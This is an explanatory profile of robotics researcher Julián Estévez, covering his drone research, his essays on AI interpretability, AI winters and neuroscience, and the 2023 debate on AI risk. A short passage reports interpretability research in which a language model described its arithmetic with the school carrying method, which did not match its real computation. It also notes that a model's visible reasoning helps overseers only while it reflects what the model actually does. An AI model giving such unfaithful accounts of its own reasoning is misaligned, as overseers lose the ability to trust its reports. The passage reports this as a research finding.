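# Julián Estévez's public writing on artificial intelligence and robots

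## Julián Estévez's career, drone research and writing on robots

Julián Estévez Sanz is a robotics researcher at the University of the Basque Country (UPV/EHU), in northern Spain, who also writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers. Most of his research concerns how several drones can carry one load and how drones can avoid each other. His popular articles cover a wider range of subjects, from how Mars rovers navigate to what people mean when they say nobody understands how AI makes decisions.

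According to the *Author archives* of Mapping Ignorance, an English-language science site, Estévez earned a master's degree in industrial engineering at the University of Navarra in 2009 and a doctorate in computer science at UPV/EHU in 2016. He teaches in the mechanical engineering department of UPV/EHU's Faculty of Engineering in Gipuzkoa, the province around San Sebastián, and does his research in the Computational Intelligence Group.

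Estévez is now an associate professor, though sources differ on his rank, mainly because some are old. He was an assistant professor when he wrote *Cooperative payload transportation with UAVs* (2017) for the robotics news site Robohub, and his biography there, *Julian Estevez*, still gives that title. The university's research portal, in *Publications by the researcher in collaboration with Julian Estevez Sanz*, lists him as *profesorado agregado*, a permanent post roughly equal to associate professor. He calls himself "Associate Professor" in Sessionize's *Julian Estevez*, a profile for conference organisers. He also says there that, outside the university, he advises start-ups, assesses AI and robotics projects for investors, and serves the European Commission as an expert on AI ethics and digital education.

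He also names machine learning and deep learning among his specialities. Machine learning builds a program by adjusting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of weighted sums, with the weights learned from examples. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Most public argument about AI concerns deep learning, but the drone systems described below use simpler methods.

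He writes for the public in English and Spanish. Mapping Ignorance has published four of his essays in English, on Mars rovers, drones that carry a hose, how AI makes decisions, and neuroscience and AI. The rover essay cites papers from as late as December 2014 and the drone essay from as late as 2015, so neither can be older than that. The Robohub article, also in English, came out on 27 April 2017. The Conversation published his article in Spanish on drones in the war in Ukraine on 16 May 2023. He also keeps a blog, Jeibros.

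Some of his academic papers are also about teaching the public. The *Julián Estévez* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2016 paper on a quadrotor workshop for Science Week, a 2018 paper on an AI workshop for schools, and a 2019 introduction to AI for high-school students that uses Scratch, a programming language in which children snap blocks together.

### Carrying a hose with several drones

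Since at least 2015, Estévez has worked on using teams of quadrotors (drones with four rotors) to carry a hanging hose or cable. Sharing the weight lets the team lift more than one drone could, and each battery lasts longer. In his Robohub article, he suggested uses such as handling cables inside buildings after a disaster, or maintenance in narrow spaces. *Hybrid Modeling of Deformable Linear Objects for Their Cooperative Transportation* (Garate Zubiaurre and Graña Romay, 2022), which also appears among Estévez's publications, adds emergency water or power supply after fires and earthquakes.

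The first difficulty is that the drones do not automatically share the weight equally. Estévez describes this problem in *System of quadrotors for the transportation of deformable linear objects*, published in Mapping Ignorance, using three drones in a row with two sections of hose between them. A uniform hose hanging still between two points forms a catenary, the curve y = a cosh(x/a), where a larger value of a means a flatter curve and a tauter hose. Each end of a section bears the weight of the hose between that end and the section's lowest point.

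If all three drones fly at the same height and each section weighs W, each outer drone bears half a section, W/2. The middle drone bears half of both sections, W in all, so its battery runs down first. To share the load equally, each drone must bear 2W/3, so the middle one can take only W/3 from each side. The lowest point of each section therefore has to move towards the middle drone. Estévez's strategy achieves this by lowering the middle drone while the outer two keep their height.

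How far the middle drone must descend depends on how far apart the drones are. For hose sections three metres long, the catenary equations give a drop of about 83 centimetres when neighbouring drones are 2.3 metres apart horizontally, but only about 61 centimetres when they are 2.7 metres apart. That 40-centimetre increase in spacing also almost doubles the sideways pull of the hose on each outer drone. A small error in horizontal position therefore changes both the height at which the middle drone should fly and the force the outer drones have to resist. This holds for a hose at rest or nearly so. Once the team moves, each drone also tugs on its neighbours through the hose, and wind pushes on both the drones and the hose.

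Estévez's group splits the task into two stages. The drones first take positions in which they all use the same amount of energy, and then they travel, each following the one ahead. *Online fuzzy modulated adaptive PD control for cooperative aerial transportation of deformable linear objects*, a 2017 paper by Estévez, Manuel Graña and José Manuel López-Guede, covers the second stage and assumes that the first is solved.

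The controller in that paper starts from a standard device of engineering, the proportional-derivative or PD controller. At each moment it measures the error e, the gap between where the drone should be and where it is, and applies a correction of the form

u = K_p e + K_d (de/dt).

The first term pushes the drone harder the further it is from its target. The second responds to how fast the error is changing, and damps the motion so that the drone does not swing past the target. The quality of the flight depends on the two constants, K_p and K_d, which are called the gains. The team uses this type of controller for both the tilt and the path of each quadrotor.

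In earlier papers, Estévez and his colleagues chose the gains before take-off using particle swarm optimisation, a search method that tries many candidate settings at once and shifts them towards the best found so far. Gains fixed in advance suit the conditions they were tuned for, and by 2017 the group had concluded that they were inadequate for the pull of the hose and changing wind. The new controller therefore adjusts K_p and K_d during the flight by gradient descent. It calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each gain would reduce the error, then changes the gain in that direction. A second layer uses fuzzy logic to regulate how strongly these adjustments act. Fuzzy logic replaces a yes-or-no test such as "the error is large" with a degree between 0 and 1, so the adaptation can come in gradually.

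Gradient descent is also the usual way to train a neural network. Here, though, it tunes only a handful of numbers, and an engineer knows beforehand what each of them does.

Estévez and his co-authors tested the controller in a detailed computer simulation and compared it with other methods, using both fixed and adjustable gains. The drones followed their leader smoothly even in strong simulated wind, and the method still worked well with larger teams. This is good evidence that the control scheme is sound, but the simulation is only as accurate as its model of the hose. In his Robohub article, which cites the controller paper, Estévez wrote that a robust working system would still need "hundreds of real tests under wind conditions and variable payloads". Judging by the paper titles in dblp, the group's physical experiments from those years used a single robot with a hose. They relied on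 reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error with a reward for success.

The model's catenary equations break down when the drones come too close together or drift too far apart, and the control system then fails too. The 2022 paper by Garate Zubiaurre and Graña Romay addresses this with a rule for switching between describing each section as a catenary and as a parabola. Their tests were also simulations.

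### Avoiding collisions with a camera and a red card

Estévez's work on preventing collisions extended to real drones. *New low-cost technology to prevent drone collision* (2024), from the University of the Basque Country, describes for the public a system that he published the same year in the journal *Aerospace Science and Technology*. People still pilot most drones, even those beyond the operator's sight. If many more drones are to fly over cities, as Estévez expects, they will need to avoid one another without human help. He aimed to make this possible with cheap equipment and no radio messages between the drones.

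Each drone carries a red card and a camera. The software measures how much of the camera image is red and whether the left or right half has more red. The share of red roughly indicates distance, because a card at half the distance covers four times the area in the image. When that share passes a set threshold, the drone flies toward the side with less red. The University of the Basque Country compares this to a pedestrian who sees someone coming from the left and steps to the right.

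The rule works without any coordination between the drones because of the geometry of a head-on meeting. If a drone flying north meets one flying south and slightly to the west, the northbound drone has the other on its left, so it turns right, to the east. The southbound drone also has the other on its left, because its left is east, so it turns right, to the west. Each moves away from the other's path.

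The researchers tested the system in the laboratory on commercial drones, flying them in different directions under uncontrolled lighting to imitate an urban area. Lighting matters because the same red card looks quite different on camera in sun and in shade. The University of the Basque Country called the results positive and encouraging and reported that the system prevented collisions satisfactorily, but its announcement gave no success rate. The group released the complete software, so others can repeat the tests.

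The method's simplicity makes it cheap but also limits it. As Estévez describes it, the system responds to colour alone. A bird, a building or a drone without a card would not set off the manoeuvre, while another large red object might. A card in the exact centre of the image would give no reason to prefer either side. Estévez called the work "a small step towards fully autonomous navigation". The rule he describes is not learned from examples, so anyone can check why a drone turned left by counting the red pixels in the camera image.

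*Publicacions de Julián Estévez Sanz* on science.eus also lists for 2024 a second collision-avoidance method and two long reviews, one of AI in drone control and the other of drones that carry loads on cables.

### Finding a position, indoors and on Mars

Besides avoiding its neighbours, a drone has to know where it is. Estévez wrote about this problem for general readers in *Robot navigation on Mars*, published by Mapping Ignorance. He starts from a forecast that physical robots will enter daily life in transport, assistance and factory work. Transport robots work outdoors, where they can use GPS, but assistance and factory robots work indoors, where they cannot, so they need another way to determine their position and heading.

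One way is odometry, which estimates the robot's position from its own movement. In wheel odometry, the robot counts the turns of its wheels. Estévez divides the errors into systematic ones, such as wheels of unequal diameter or poor alignment, and non-systematic ones, such as uneven floors, unexpected objects and skidding. If one wheel is just 1% larger than the other and they are half a metre apart, the robot's heading will be off by about 11 degrees after ten metres of what should be straight driving. These errors add up until the robot reaches a point with a known location. Estévez explains that engineers therefore rely on probabilistic methods, which treat the robot's position as a range of more and less likely places.

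Like a robot in a warehouse, a rover on Mars has to work out its position without GPS. Estévez writes that NASA's Curiosity gets its tilt and heading from inertial sensors and its change of position from the turning of its wheels. It then corrects the position by visual odometry, comparing camera images taken before and after each step of less than a metre. The wheels leave a pattern of Morse code in the soil, which gives the cameras something to track on featureless ground. The design goal was a drift of no more than 10%, or ten metres, over a 100-metre drive. In the ground tests that Estévez reports, wheel odometry alone was much less accurate than visual odometry.

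The 10% goal and Estévez's statement that the rover drove on slopes of up to 31 degrees probably describe the Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, rather than Curiosity. His reference for visual odometry on Mars is a 2006 paper about those two rovers, and Curiosity did not land until 2012. The explanation of the method does not depend on which rovers these were.

The essay is about engineering, and Estévez does not discuss how the arrival of robots in factories would affect employment. No article or interview of his on automation and jobs is known.

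### Hobby drones in the war in Ukraine

Estévez is also not known to have commented on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. His writing on drones in war concerns drones with human pilots. His article for The Conversation, *Drones, un aliado bélico inesperado* ("Drones, an unexpected ally in war"; Estévez Sanz, 2023), begins with an appeal that Ukraine's defence ministry posted on Facebook on 24 February 2022, the day of the Russian invasion. The ministry asked drone owners to give their drones to experienced pilots or, if they could fly them themselves, to join patrols with a brigade defending Kyiv.

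Estévez writes that thousands of drones began to arrive that same day from inside and outside the country, as gifts from companies, hobbyists and sympathisers. They were not military equipment. In the version of the article published in the magazine Telos, he notes that some cost around €100 and that anyone could buy one with a click. He nonetheless argues that without these drones the war would not have reached the point where it stood in the spring of 2023.

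## What it means to say that nobody understands how AI decides

Anyone can check why one of Estévez's drones turned left to avoid another, because the rule depends only on where red appears in the camera image. Decisions made by deep learning are much harder to check, and journalists often state flatly that nobody understands how AI makes decisions. Estévez (2017) examined that claim for general readers in *What does the “we don’t understand how artificial intelligence takes decisions” statement mean?*, which Mapping Ignorance published on 14 August of that year.

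Estévez begins with six headlines from the specialised press, all about deep learning. Engineers get these algorithms to work and build advanced applications with them, so he asks what exactly they do not understand.

His answer starts from a very small neural network, with an input x, an output y and one layer of "hidden" neurons in between. Each hidden neuron computes

σ(wx + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

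The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight w sets how steep the curve is, and the constant b, called the bias, shifts it sideways. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the inputs produce the outputs the programmer wants. Small changes in either can greatly change the output.

Estévez then turns to the universal approximation theorem, which he calls "the shocking part". The theorem states that, for any continuous function on a limited range, say from 0 to 1, and any margin of error, however small, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin of the function over the whole range. Mathematicians proved this for the sigmoid in 1989.

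When w is large, the sigmoid becomes a nearly vertical step. With w = 100 and b = −40, for instance, the neuron's output is close to 0 when x is below 0.4 and close to 1 when x is above it. Subtracting the output of a second neuron with its step at 0.6 leaves a block of height 1 between 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying the block by a number sets its height, so a row of blocks can follow a curve the way a bar chart does. For the curve y = x² between 0 and 1, ten blocks leave an error of at most about 0.1, and a hundred blocks with steep enough sides leave about 0.01. This is why Estévez can say that more hidden neurons give a better approximation.

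Estévez concludes from the theorem that scientists cannot predict how the tuning will go, because the network could become any of infinitely many functions. They can see which outputs go with which inputs, and they understand the mathematics. He applies the same reasoning to deep networks, which have far more numbers to adjust. He ends by warning that this could lead to "undesirable results or not planned learning".

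### What the theorem leaves unexplained

The essay contains two minor errors. Estévez lists x among the values that training adjusts, but x is the input, and training changes only the weights and biases. He also writes that for any function there is a network whose output is that function, but the theorem covers continuous functions and guarantees only an approximation. It doesn't cover a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, because a sigmoid network's output must pass through the values in between.

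A more serious problem is that the theorem does not support the conclusion he draws from it. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials, sums such as 3x² − x + 5, can also approximate any continuous function on a limited range, yet polynomials are not considered mysterious. Having infinitely many possibilities does not make a method mysterious either. There are infinitely many straight lines y = wx + b, yet a textbook formula gives the one that best fits a set of points. Envisioning's glossary entry *Universal approximation theorem* gives the theorem a more modest role, which is to show that neural networks are not fundamentally limited in what they can represent, so that the open questions become how training finds good weights and how well the result works on new data.

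Training is also hard to foresee because deep networks have no formula for the best weights. The computer starts from random numbers and improves them in a great many small steps, and a different start usually leads to different weights. Many of these different sets of weights produce the same outputs. If a layer has ten hidden neurons, an engineer can arrange them, along with their connections, in 3,628,800 ways without changing any output. A weight therefore has little meaning apart from the others around it.

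Still, Estévez is right that the people who train a network cannot tell from the training plan what it will learn. Current safety practice is based on this assumption. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes three jobs: auditing models for worrying tendencies before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. If developers could predict a model's behaviour from its training plan, they would have much less to audit.

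But Estévez responds to the headlines about how AI decides mostly by explaining how it learns. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the network computes one particular function, so the infinitely many others it could have learned no longer matter. People may still be unable to explain why the network rejected a particular applicant.

### A refused loan

"Understanding how AI decides" could mean knowing how the system learned, knowing every calculation behind an answer, or having a reason that a person can follow. An invented example shows how much these differ.

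Suppose a lender uses a network with two inputs, income and debt, each in units of €10,000. It has two hidden neurons:

h1 = max(0, 2 × income − debt)

h2 = max(0, debt − income)

score = 3 × h1 − 2 × h2 + 1

The lender grants the loan if the score is at least zero. For an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 2, h1 = 0, h2 = 1 and the score is −1, so the lender refuses. If the debt were only 1, h1 would be 1, h2 would be 0 and the score would be 4, so the lender would grant the loan.

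The lender's programmer can describe exactly how the computer learned. It went through past loans, compared each score with whether the borrower repaid, and adjusted the weights to reduce the errors. But that description is the same for every applicant, so it doesn't explain why this one was refused.

The calculation is also completely known, since it fits on three lines. Yet it is easy to draw the wrong reason from it. The second neuron measures how far debt exceeds income, so a bank clerk might well tell the applicant, "You owe more than you earn." That is not why the lender refused. When debt lies between one and two times income, both neurons are active and the score works out as

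8 × income − 5 × debt + 1.

For an income of 1, this reaches zero at a debt of 1.8. Someone who earned 1 and owed 1.5 would therefore get the loan despite owing more than they earned. A correct reason would be "With your income, we lend to people who owe no more than 1.8." The limit is not a fixed multiple of income, because at an income of 2 it is 3.4, or 1.7 times income.

So a person can know the procedure and every number, and still give a false explanation that sounds sensible. This is also why it can be unclear what "transparency" means. The philosopher Andrés Páez notes that ethical guidelines for AI constantly call for transparent algorithms, although there is no standard definition of one. The lender could publish the training program, the weights or the limit of 1.8 and call any of them transparency, but only the limit would help the applicant much. In *Transparencia, explicabilidad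 y confianza en los sistemas de aprendizaje automático*, Páez (2025) also regards the common claim that transparency makes people trust AI as largely an assumption. An applicant who learned about the limit might think it unfair and trust the lender less.

People also want explanations for different purposes. In a Scientific American article, Jason Matheny, then director of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, recalls intelligence analysts who were keen to use an AI model, but only if they could explain it to a decision maker such as the secretary of defense. They did not want to suspect that the system was wrong without knowing why. An expert interviewed by the technology site Built In values explanations as a "sanity check" that helps separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. Vincenzo Innocente, a CERN physicist quoted in another Scientific American article, thinks correct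 answers are not enough even when nobody doubts them, because a scientist who can tell cats from dogs also wants to say what the difference is.

The need is greatest where nobody can check the answers against results. *Deep learning and ignorance*, a column in the trade magazine KMWorld, contrasts hiring with the board game Go and with weather forecasting. A Go program either wins or loses, and tomorrow's weather will show whether today's forecast was right. An employer never sees how rejected candidates would have done in the job. Likewise, the lender never finds out whether the refused applicant would have repaid.

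### From nine numbers to billions

The loan network has nine weights and biases, two of which are zero, while large models have billions. Reading a billion of them at one per second, without sleeping, would take almost 32 years. According to the column in KMWorld, human brains "simply can't hold in place" that many variables and connections.

Size alone doesn't fully explain this, though, because ordinary software is also enormous. According to the magazine Eurozine, Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, believed that nobody could ever properly understand a program like Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about ten thousand lines of code. The average iPhone app was about five times as long in 2013, and Google's software has roughly two billion lines.

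Ordinary software still differs from a trained network in that somebody wrote each line for a purpose. Colleagues can often recover that purpose from comments, names and tests, at least for the part that went wrong. Nobody chose a weight of 0.0137 in a trained network, which is just the value it had when the adjustments stopped.

The number of cases also grows very fast as neurons are added. Each hidden neuron in the loan example is either active or at zero, and the network uses a different formula for each combination that can occur. Two neurons give three formulas here, one for debts below income, one for debts between one and two times income, and one for larger debts. With 300 neurons, there are 2^300 conceivable combinations, a number with 91 digits. Many can never occur, but far too many remain for anyone to list and explain each one.

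In the example, each neuron also happens to measure something with a name, such as the excess of debt over income. But in large networks a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a single idea is spread over many neurons. Fazi (2021) argues in *Beyond Human* that human ways of representing things no longer constrain these computations, so it is an open question whether people can put them in human terms at all. If they cannot, some decisions may have no faithful explanation short enough for a person to follow, even though the calculation behind them is complete.

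### What researchers can now see inside

Work published since the essay suggests that people can recover some of the reasons for an AI's decisions, with a lot of effort. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied one of the company's language models. They looked for "features", patterns of activity that tend to appear with one recognisable subject, and traced how some features influence others as the model produces an answer.

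When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active and helped to produce the answer, Austin. To check that this wasn't a coincidence, they replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step of identifying the state, at least on that question.

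Their results on arithmetic bear directly on Estévez's warning about "not planned learning". To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit. Nobody had programmed this method. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. This explanation was easy to follow but did not match the calculation, much like the clerk's account of the refused loan.

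The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what was happening. But they made progress on explaining what a network has learned without solving the problem of predicting what it will learn, which shows that the two problems are separate. Estévez's answer, which is based on the unpredictability of tuning, does not really allow for this.

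An easier way to look for reasons is to read the text in which many recent models work through a problem before they answer. This visible reasoning is useful to overseers only as long as models need it and it reflects what they are doing. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) examines how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation may become harder. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities, as well as published research and the AI Security Institute's own analysis. Such interviews can identify ways oversight might fail, but they cannot measure whether it has already weakened.

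On the whole, Estévez's answer has held up better than his argument for it. Developers still cannot predict in detail what a network will learn. They have better tools for examining what it has learned than they had in 2017, but networks have also become much larger.

### Bias, responsibility and the law

Estévez's essay uses "bias" only to mean the constant b. He is an AI ethics expert for the European Commission, but he appears to have published nothing on algorithmic bias (systematic error that disadvantages a group of people) or on who should be held responsible for an AI system's mistakes.

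His known remarks on regulation are about civilian drones. In 2013 he wrote that the law had to settle some ambiguities, and imagined dozens of drones with cameras delivering pizzas across a city. He asked whether people in the street should be protected from the cameras or whether being filmed is simply part of being in public. He added that nobody worries about what pizza couriers on motorbikes see. He also liked a line from a documentary about imagining a ban on fire because the first person to use it got burned. These remarks suggest some impatience with bans, but reading them as a position on AI law would go too far.

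The European Union has since included a right to an explanation in its AI Act of 2024. Article 86 covers most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It applies when an organisation uses such a system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. In the loan example, the lender could probably comply by saying that software scored the application and that the debt was above the limit of 1.8 for that income, whereas a list of the nine weights would explain little.

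The Act's bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and its duties for companies that make general-purpose models in August 2025. Both are in force as of December 2026. Under the original timetable, Article 86 and most duties on high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk duties, with those for credit scoring starting no later than December 2027.

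## Exaggerated promises, AI winters and warnings of catastrophe

Another of Estévez's essays for Mapping Ignorance, *The convergence of neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, discusses whether the progress of deep learning would last. The essay is undated but probably came out after August 2017. Its only reference is a paper from 2017, and the site's archive of his essays, which seems to run from newest to oldest, lists it above his August 2017 essay on how AI decides.

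He reported that several researchers, whom he did not name, were warning of an AI winter, a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after it fails to meet expectations. He doubted the warning, writing "Personally, I wouldn't be so sure", and predicted that AI would work much more closely with neuroscience from then on. He also wrote that "we are still ages from obtaining a general AI", roughly a system that can handle the range of problems a person can.

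He then blurs the point by suggesting "AI winter" as a possible name for the time the two sciences need to take their next step. An AI winter is a loss of money and interest, but he expected researchers in both fields to be hard at work.

### Earlier winters

The researchers' worries had a precedent in machine translation. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating about sixty Russian sentences into English, and its backers spoke of solving machine translation within a few years. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found it slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. According to Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, the funding stopped abruptly and the field came "to a virtual end" for over a decade.

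Funding rules as well as disappointment contributed to the AI winter. In 1969 the US Congress restricted the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, to projects directly related to military work. This hurt basic research in many fields, including AI. As Popular Science also recounts, some AI researchers kept their grants by giving their work other names, including "machine learning".

The next boom came in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. A column in Communications of the ACM describes "a flood of public money" and many start-ups before the bubble burst. Expert systems were expensive to maintain because every exception a specialist had forgotten to mention needed another hand-written rule.

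In January 2020 BBC News was still asking researchers whether a new AI winter was near. Mind Matters (2020), commenting on that article, answered "Yes, and no" and listed what AI had achieved in the 2010s, including IBM's victory in the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 and the Go program AlphaGo's defeat of the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Estévez was right to doubt that a winter was coming. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 a few months after the BBC article and ChatGPT in November 2022, and investors put large sums into AI.

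### What AI was to gain from the brain

Estévez finds it paradoxical that AI researchers had to rediscover neuroscience, since AI grew out of it. *Cajal's legacy in the digital era* (2025) traces that origin to Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the Spanish anatomist who argued that the nervous system consists of separate cells. An artificial neuron is a very crude copy of such a cell, so it is odd that Estévez lists neural networks among the mathematical ideas that neuroscience could help AI move beyond.

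Estévez gives two reasons for expecting neuroscience to help AI, both from a paper he cites, *Neuroscience-inspired artificial intelligence* (2017), by Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind and three colleagues. Brain research can suggest new algorithms, and it can also support existing ones, because an algorithm found in the brain is more likely to be a useful part of a general intelligence.

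The best-known case of such support is temporal-difference learning, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s. The program keeps an estimate V of how much reward will follow from each situation, and after each step it computes its surprise:

δ = reward received + V(new situation) − V(old situation)

If it expected 5, received 2 and now expects another 4, then δ = 1 and it raises the old estimate a little. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that dopamine cells in monkeys fire in much the same pattern as δ. This was a major discovery about dopamine and encouraging for AI, but the engineers already had the algorithm.

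Estévez sets this approach apart from attempts to simulate a whole brain, which he associates with Henry Markram, Dharmendra Modha and Stephen Larson. He reports that these researchers think a million lines of code would be enough. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had given the same figure in 2010, reasoning from the amount of information in the human genome. The figure is a poor measure of the task's difficulty, because a short program can describe how one neuron behaves, but a simulation also requires data on how some 86 billion of them are connected. Estévez repeats the estimate without comment and turns to methods that imitate only how the brain learns.

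One of them is reinforcement learning, the method of trial, error and reward that his own group used with a robot and a hose. He writes that it had been out of fashion because it needs hundreds or thousands of attempts, and that neuroscience revived it as a model of how people learn to ride a bicycle. He was right about the revival, though the resemblance to human learning has had little to do with it. Developers now use the method to train most leading language models, rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

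Early image-recognition networks gave every pixel equal priority, whereas a person looks at whatever moves or stands out. Estévez expected networks with this kind of selective attention to need less computation. Attention did become central to AI, but in another form. A language model calculates how much each word draws on the other words in the text. The basic version compares every word with every other, so a text of 1,000 words requires about a million comparisons and one of 2,000 words about four million. This form of attention became popular because it works well and runs efficiently on parallel hardware, even though it requires a lot of computation for long texts.

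He also discusses forgetting. When engineers train a network on a second task, the new adjustments can wipe out what it learned from the first. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, makes it costly to change the weights that mattered most for the old task. Suppose that a weight w has the value 0 after the first task and that the second task would work best with w = 1. The computer then minimises

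(w − 1)² + F w²,

where F measures how important the weight was for the first task. The minimum lies at w = 1/(1 + F). With F = 9 the weight moves only to 0.1, and with F = 0.25 it moves to 0.8. Estévez writes that such a network can learn different things "without losing any information", which is too strong. The weight nearly always moves somewhat, so the method limits forgetting and does not abolish it.

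Language models now routinely learn from a handful of examples, which Estévez called "a very hard task for AI". Given two or three examples of an unfamiliar format, a model will usually continue the pattern. Developers achieved this mainly by training large networks on enormous amounts of text, far more language than any child encounters.

### Progress without much neuroscience

Since then, AI researchers have brought their own forecasts forward. In a 2022 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the researchers' combined answers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, that date was 2047.

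Estévez's "ages" is too vague to judge right or wrong, but it is hard to reconcile with the range of a single language model, which can now translate, write software and solve hard mathematics problems.

Estévez's belief that AI would gain from new algorithms has held up better. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the attention-based design behind most current language models.

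A better algorithm does not have to come from the brain, though. A report by the US National Academies cites Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, for the view that computational approaches tend to beat brain-inspired ones. In slides for a National Academies workshop, a speaker who had worked on MICrONS, a large project to map the wiring of a piece of mouse brain, asked why AI has "largely decoupled" from neuroscience and why the project had not had more effect on AI. The slides separate neuroscience ideas, which are cheap to try on a computer, from new experiments on brains, which are expensive and have so far contributed little to large AI models.

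Other prominent researchers shared Estévez's expectation. In October 2022 a group that included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning, published a white paper urging more research combining neuroscience and AI. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* presented such research as the way to the next generation of AI. ChatGPT appeared that November. Speakers at another National Academies workshop still held that brain research can inform AI algorithms, and it may yet do so. But the close partnership Estévez predicted has not driven AI's progress since his essay.

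### Machine learning against COVID-19

The essay ends with a promise in the other direction, that machine learning had permanently changed neuroscience and would help diagnose patients and develop medicines. The pandemic tested such hopes, and Estévez helped check the results. EHU's *JULIAN ESTEVEZ SANZ-rekin lankidetzan egindako argitalpenak*, a Basque-language publication list, includes two papers he co-wrote on data from COVID-19 patients in the province of Álava, one on predicting triage. He then co-wrote a much wider review, *Machine Learning First Response to COVID-19* (Badiola Zabala, López Guede and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal Electronics.

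The team looked for original studies from 2020 to 2022 that used real patient data to build models for clinical decisions. They searched the Web of Science and IEEE databases for papers combining terms for the virus with terms for AI, and followed PRISMA, a standard protocol for finding and selecting studies. They kept 220 of the more than 1,000 papers the search returned. They left out papers they could not access, so the sample leans towards open-access work and publishers their university subscribes to.

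For each study, they checked whether the data were public, which kinds of model the researchers used, which facts about patients went into the models, how the researchers validated them, and how well the models performed. The studies mainly used models to sort patients by severity, predict who would need hospital or intensive care, identify risk factors for death, and search for treatments.

Badiola Zabala and colleagues concluded that the models could be useful in all four areas, but that the literature lacked the robust validation needed to bring them into hospitals. Data and methods also varied too much between studies. An invented example shows why validation in one place is not enough. Suppose a model correctly flags 90% of the patients who will need intensive care and wrongly flags 10% of those who will not. In a hospital where 200 of 1,000 patients need intensive care, it flags 180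 who need it and 80 who don't, so about 69% of its warnings are right. In a clinic where only 20 of 1,000 need it, the model flags 18 who need it and 98 who don't. Only about 16% of its warnings there are right, so the clinic's doctors would soon learn to ignore them.

The published peer review shows that Badiola Zabala and colleagues added the clearest warning in their literature review after a reviewer complained that its final message was unclear. The new paragraph says that the data in most of the studies were "sketchy and noisy" and that medicine badly needs standard ways of collecting them. Another reviewer suspected that the analysis rested on abstracts or automated summaries. The team replied that they had read all 220 papers themselves and did not trust AI tools to do this. They also stressed that they had not done a meta-analysis, which would have combined the results statistically.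 Their review is therefore good evidence about how researchers worked, but it gives no overall figure for the models' accuracy.

This is the closest Estévez has come to checking what AI can do outside his own field. He does not appear to have corrected a claim about a particular AI system in an article or interview.

### The two statements of 2023

By 2023 public debate had shifted from whether AI would disappoint to whether it might become too powerful. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation focused on extreme risks from technology, called in an open letter for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that governments would impose if the laboratories refused.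 They proposed that developers and independent experts use the time to agree on shared safety rules, but the laboratories did not pause.

In a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no specific measures, which made it easier to sign for people who were building AI systems, including Hassabis, whose paper Estévez had relied on.

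Estévez does not appear to have commented on either statement, or on existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. His remark that general AI is ages away does not establish what he would think about that risk. Bengio and LeCun agreed about the value of neuroscience, but Bengio signed both statements and LeCun has dismissed fears of such a catastrophe.

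### The argument in the Spanish press

Spanish readers came across this argument mostly in newspapers. In *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, García-Orosa, González-Arias, Forja-Pena and colleagues (2026) collected 2,705 articles that mentioned AI, published between December 2022 and November 2023 in six Spanish outlets, including El País, El Mundo and ElDiario.es. They searched these for the word *riesgo* ("risk") and sorted 547 statements by who or what was in danger.

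| In danger | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Civilisation and humanity | 27.7% |
| Individuals | 26.5% |
| The economy | 17.9% |
| Social groups | 10.4% |
| Institutions | 8.6% |
| Technical systems and infrastructure | 8.0% |
| The environment | 0.9% |

The first category includes autonomous weapons, disinformation campaigns and espionage as well as extinction. The counts also need some caution, because the paper gives 111 passages in El Confidencial containing the word "risk" but 282 containing it in connection with AI. These figures cannot both be right if the second group is part of the first.

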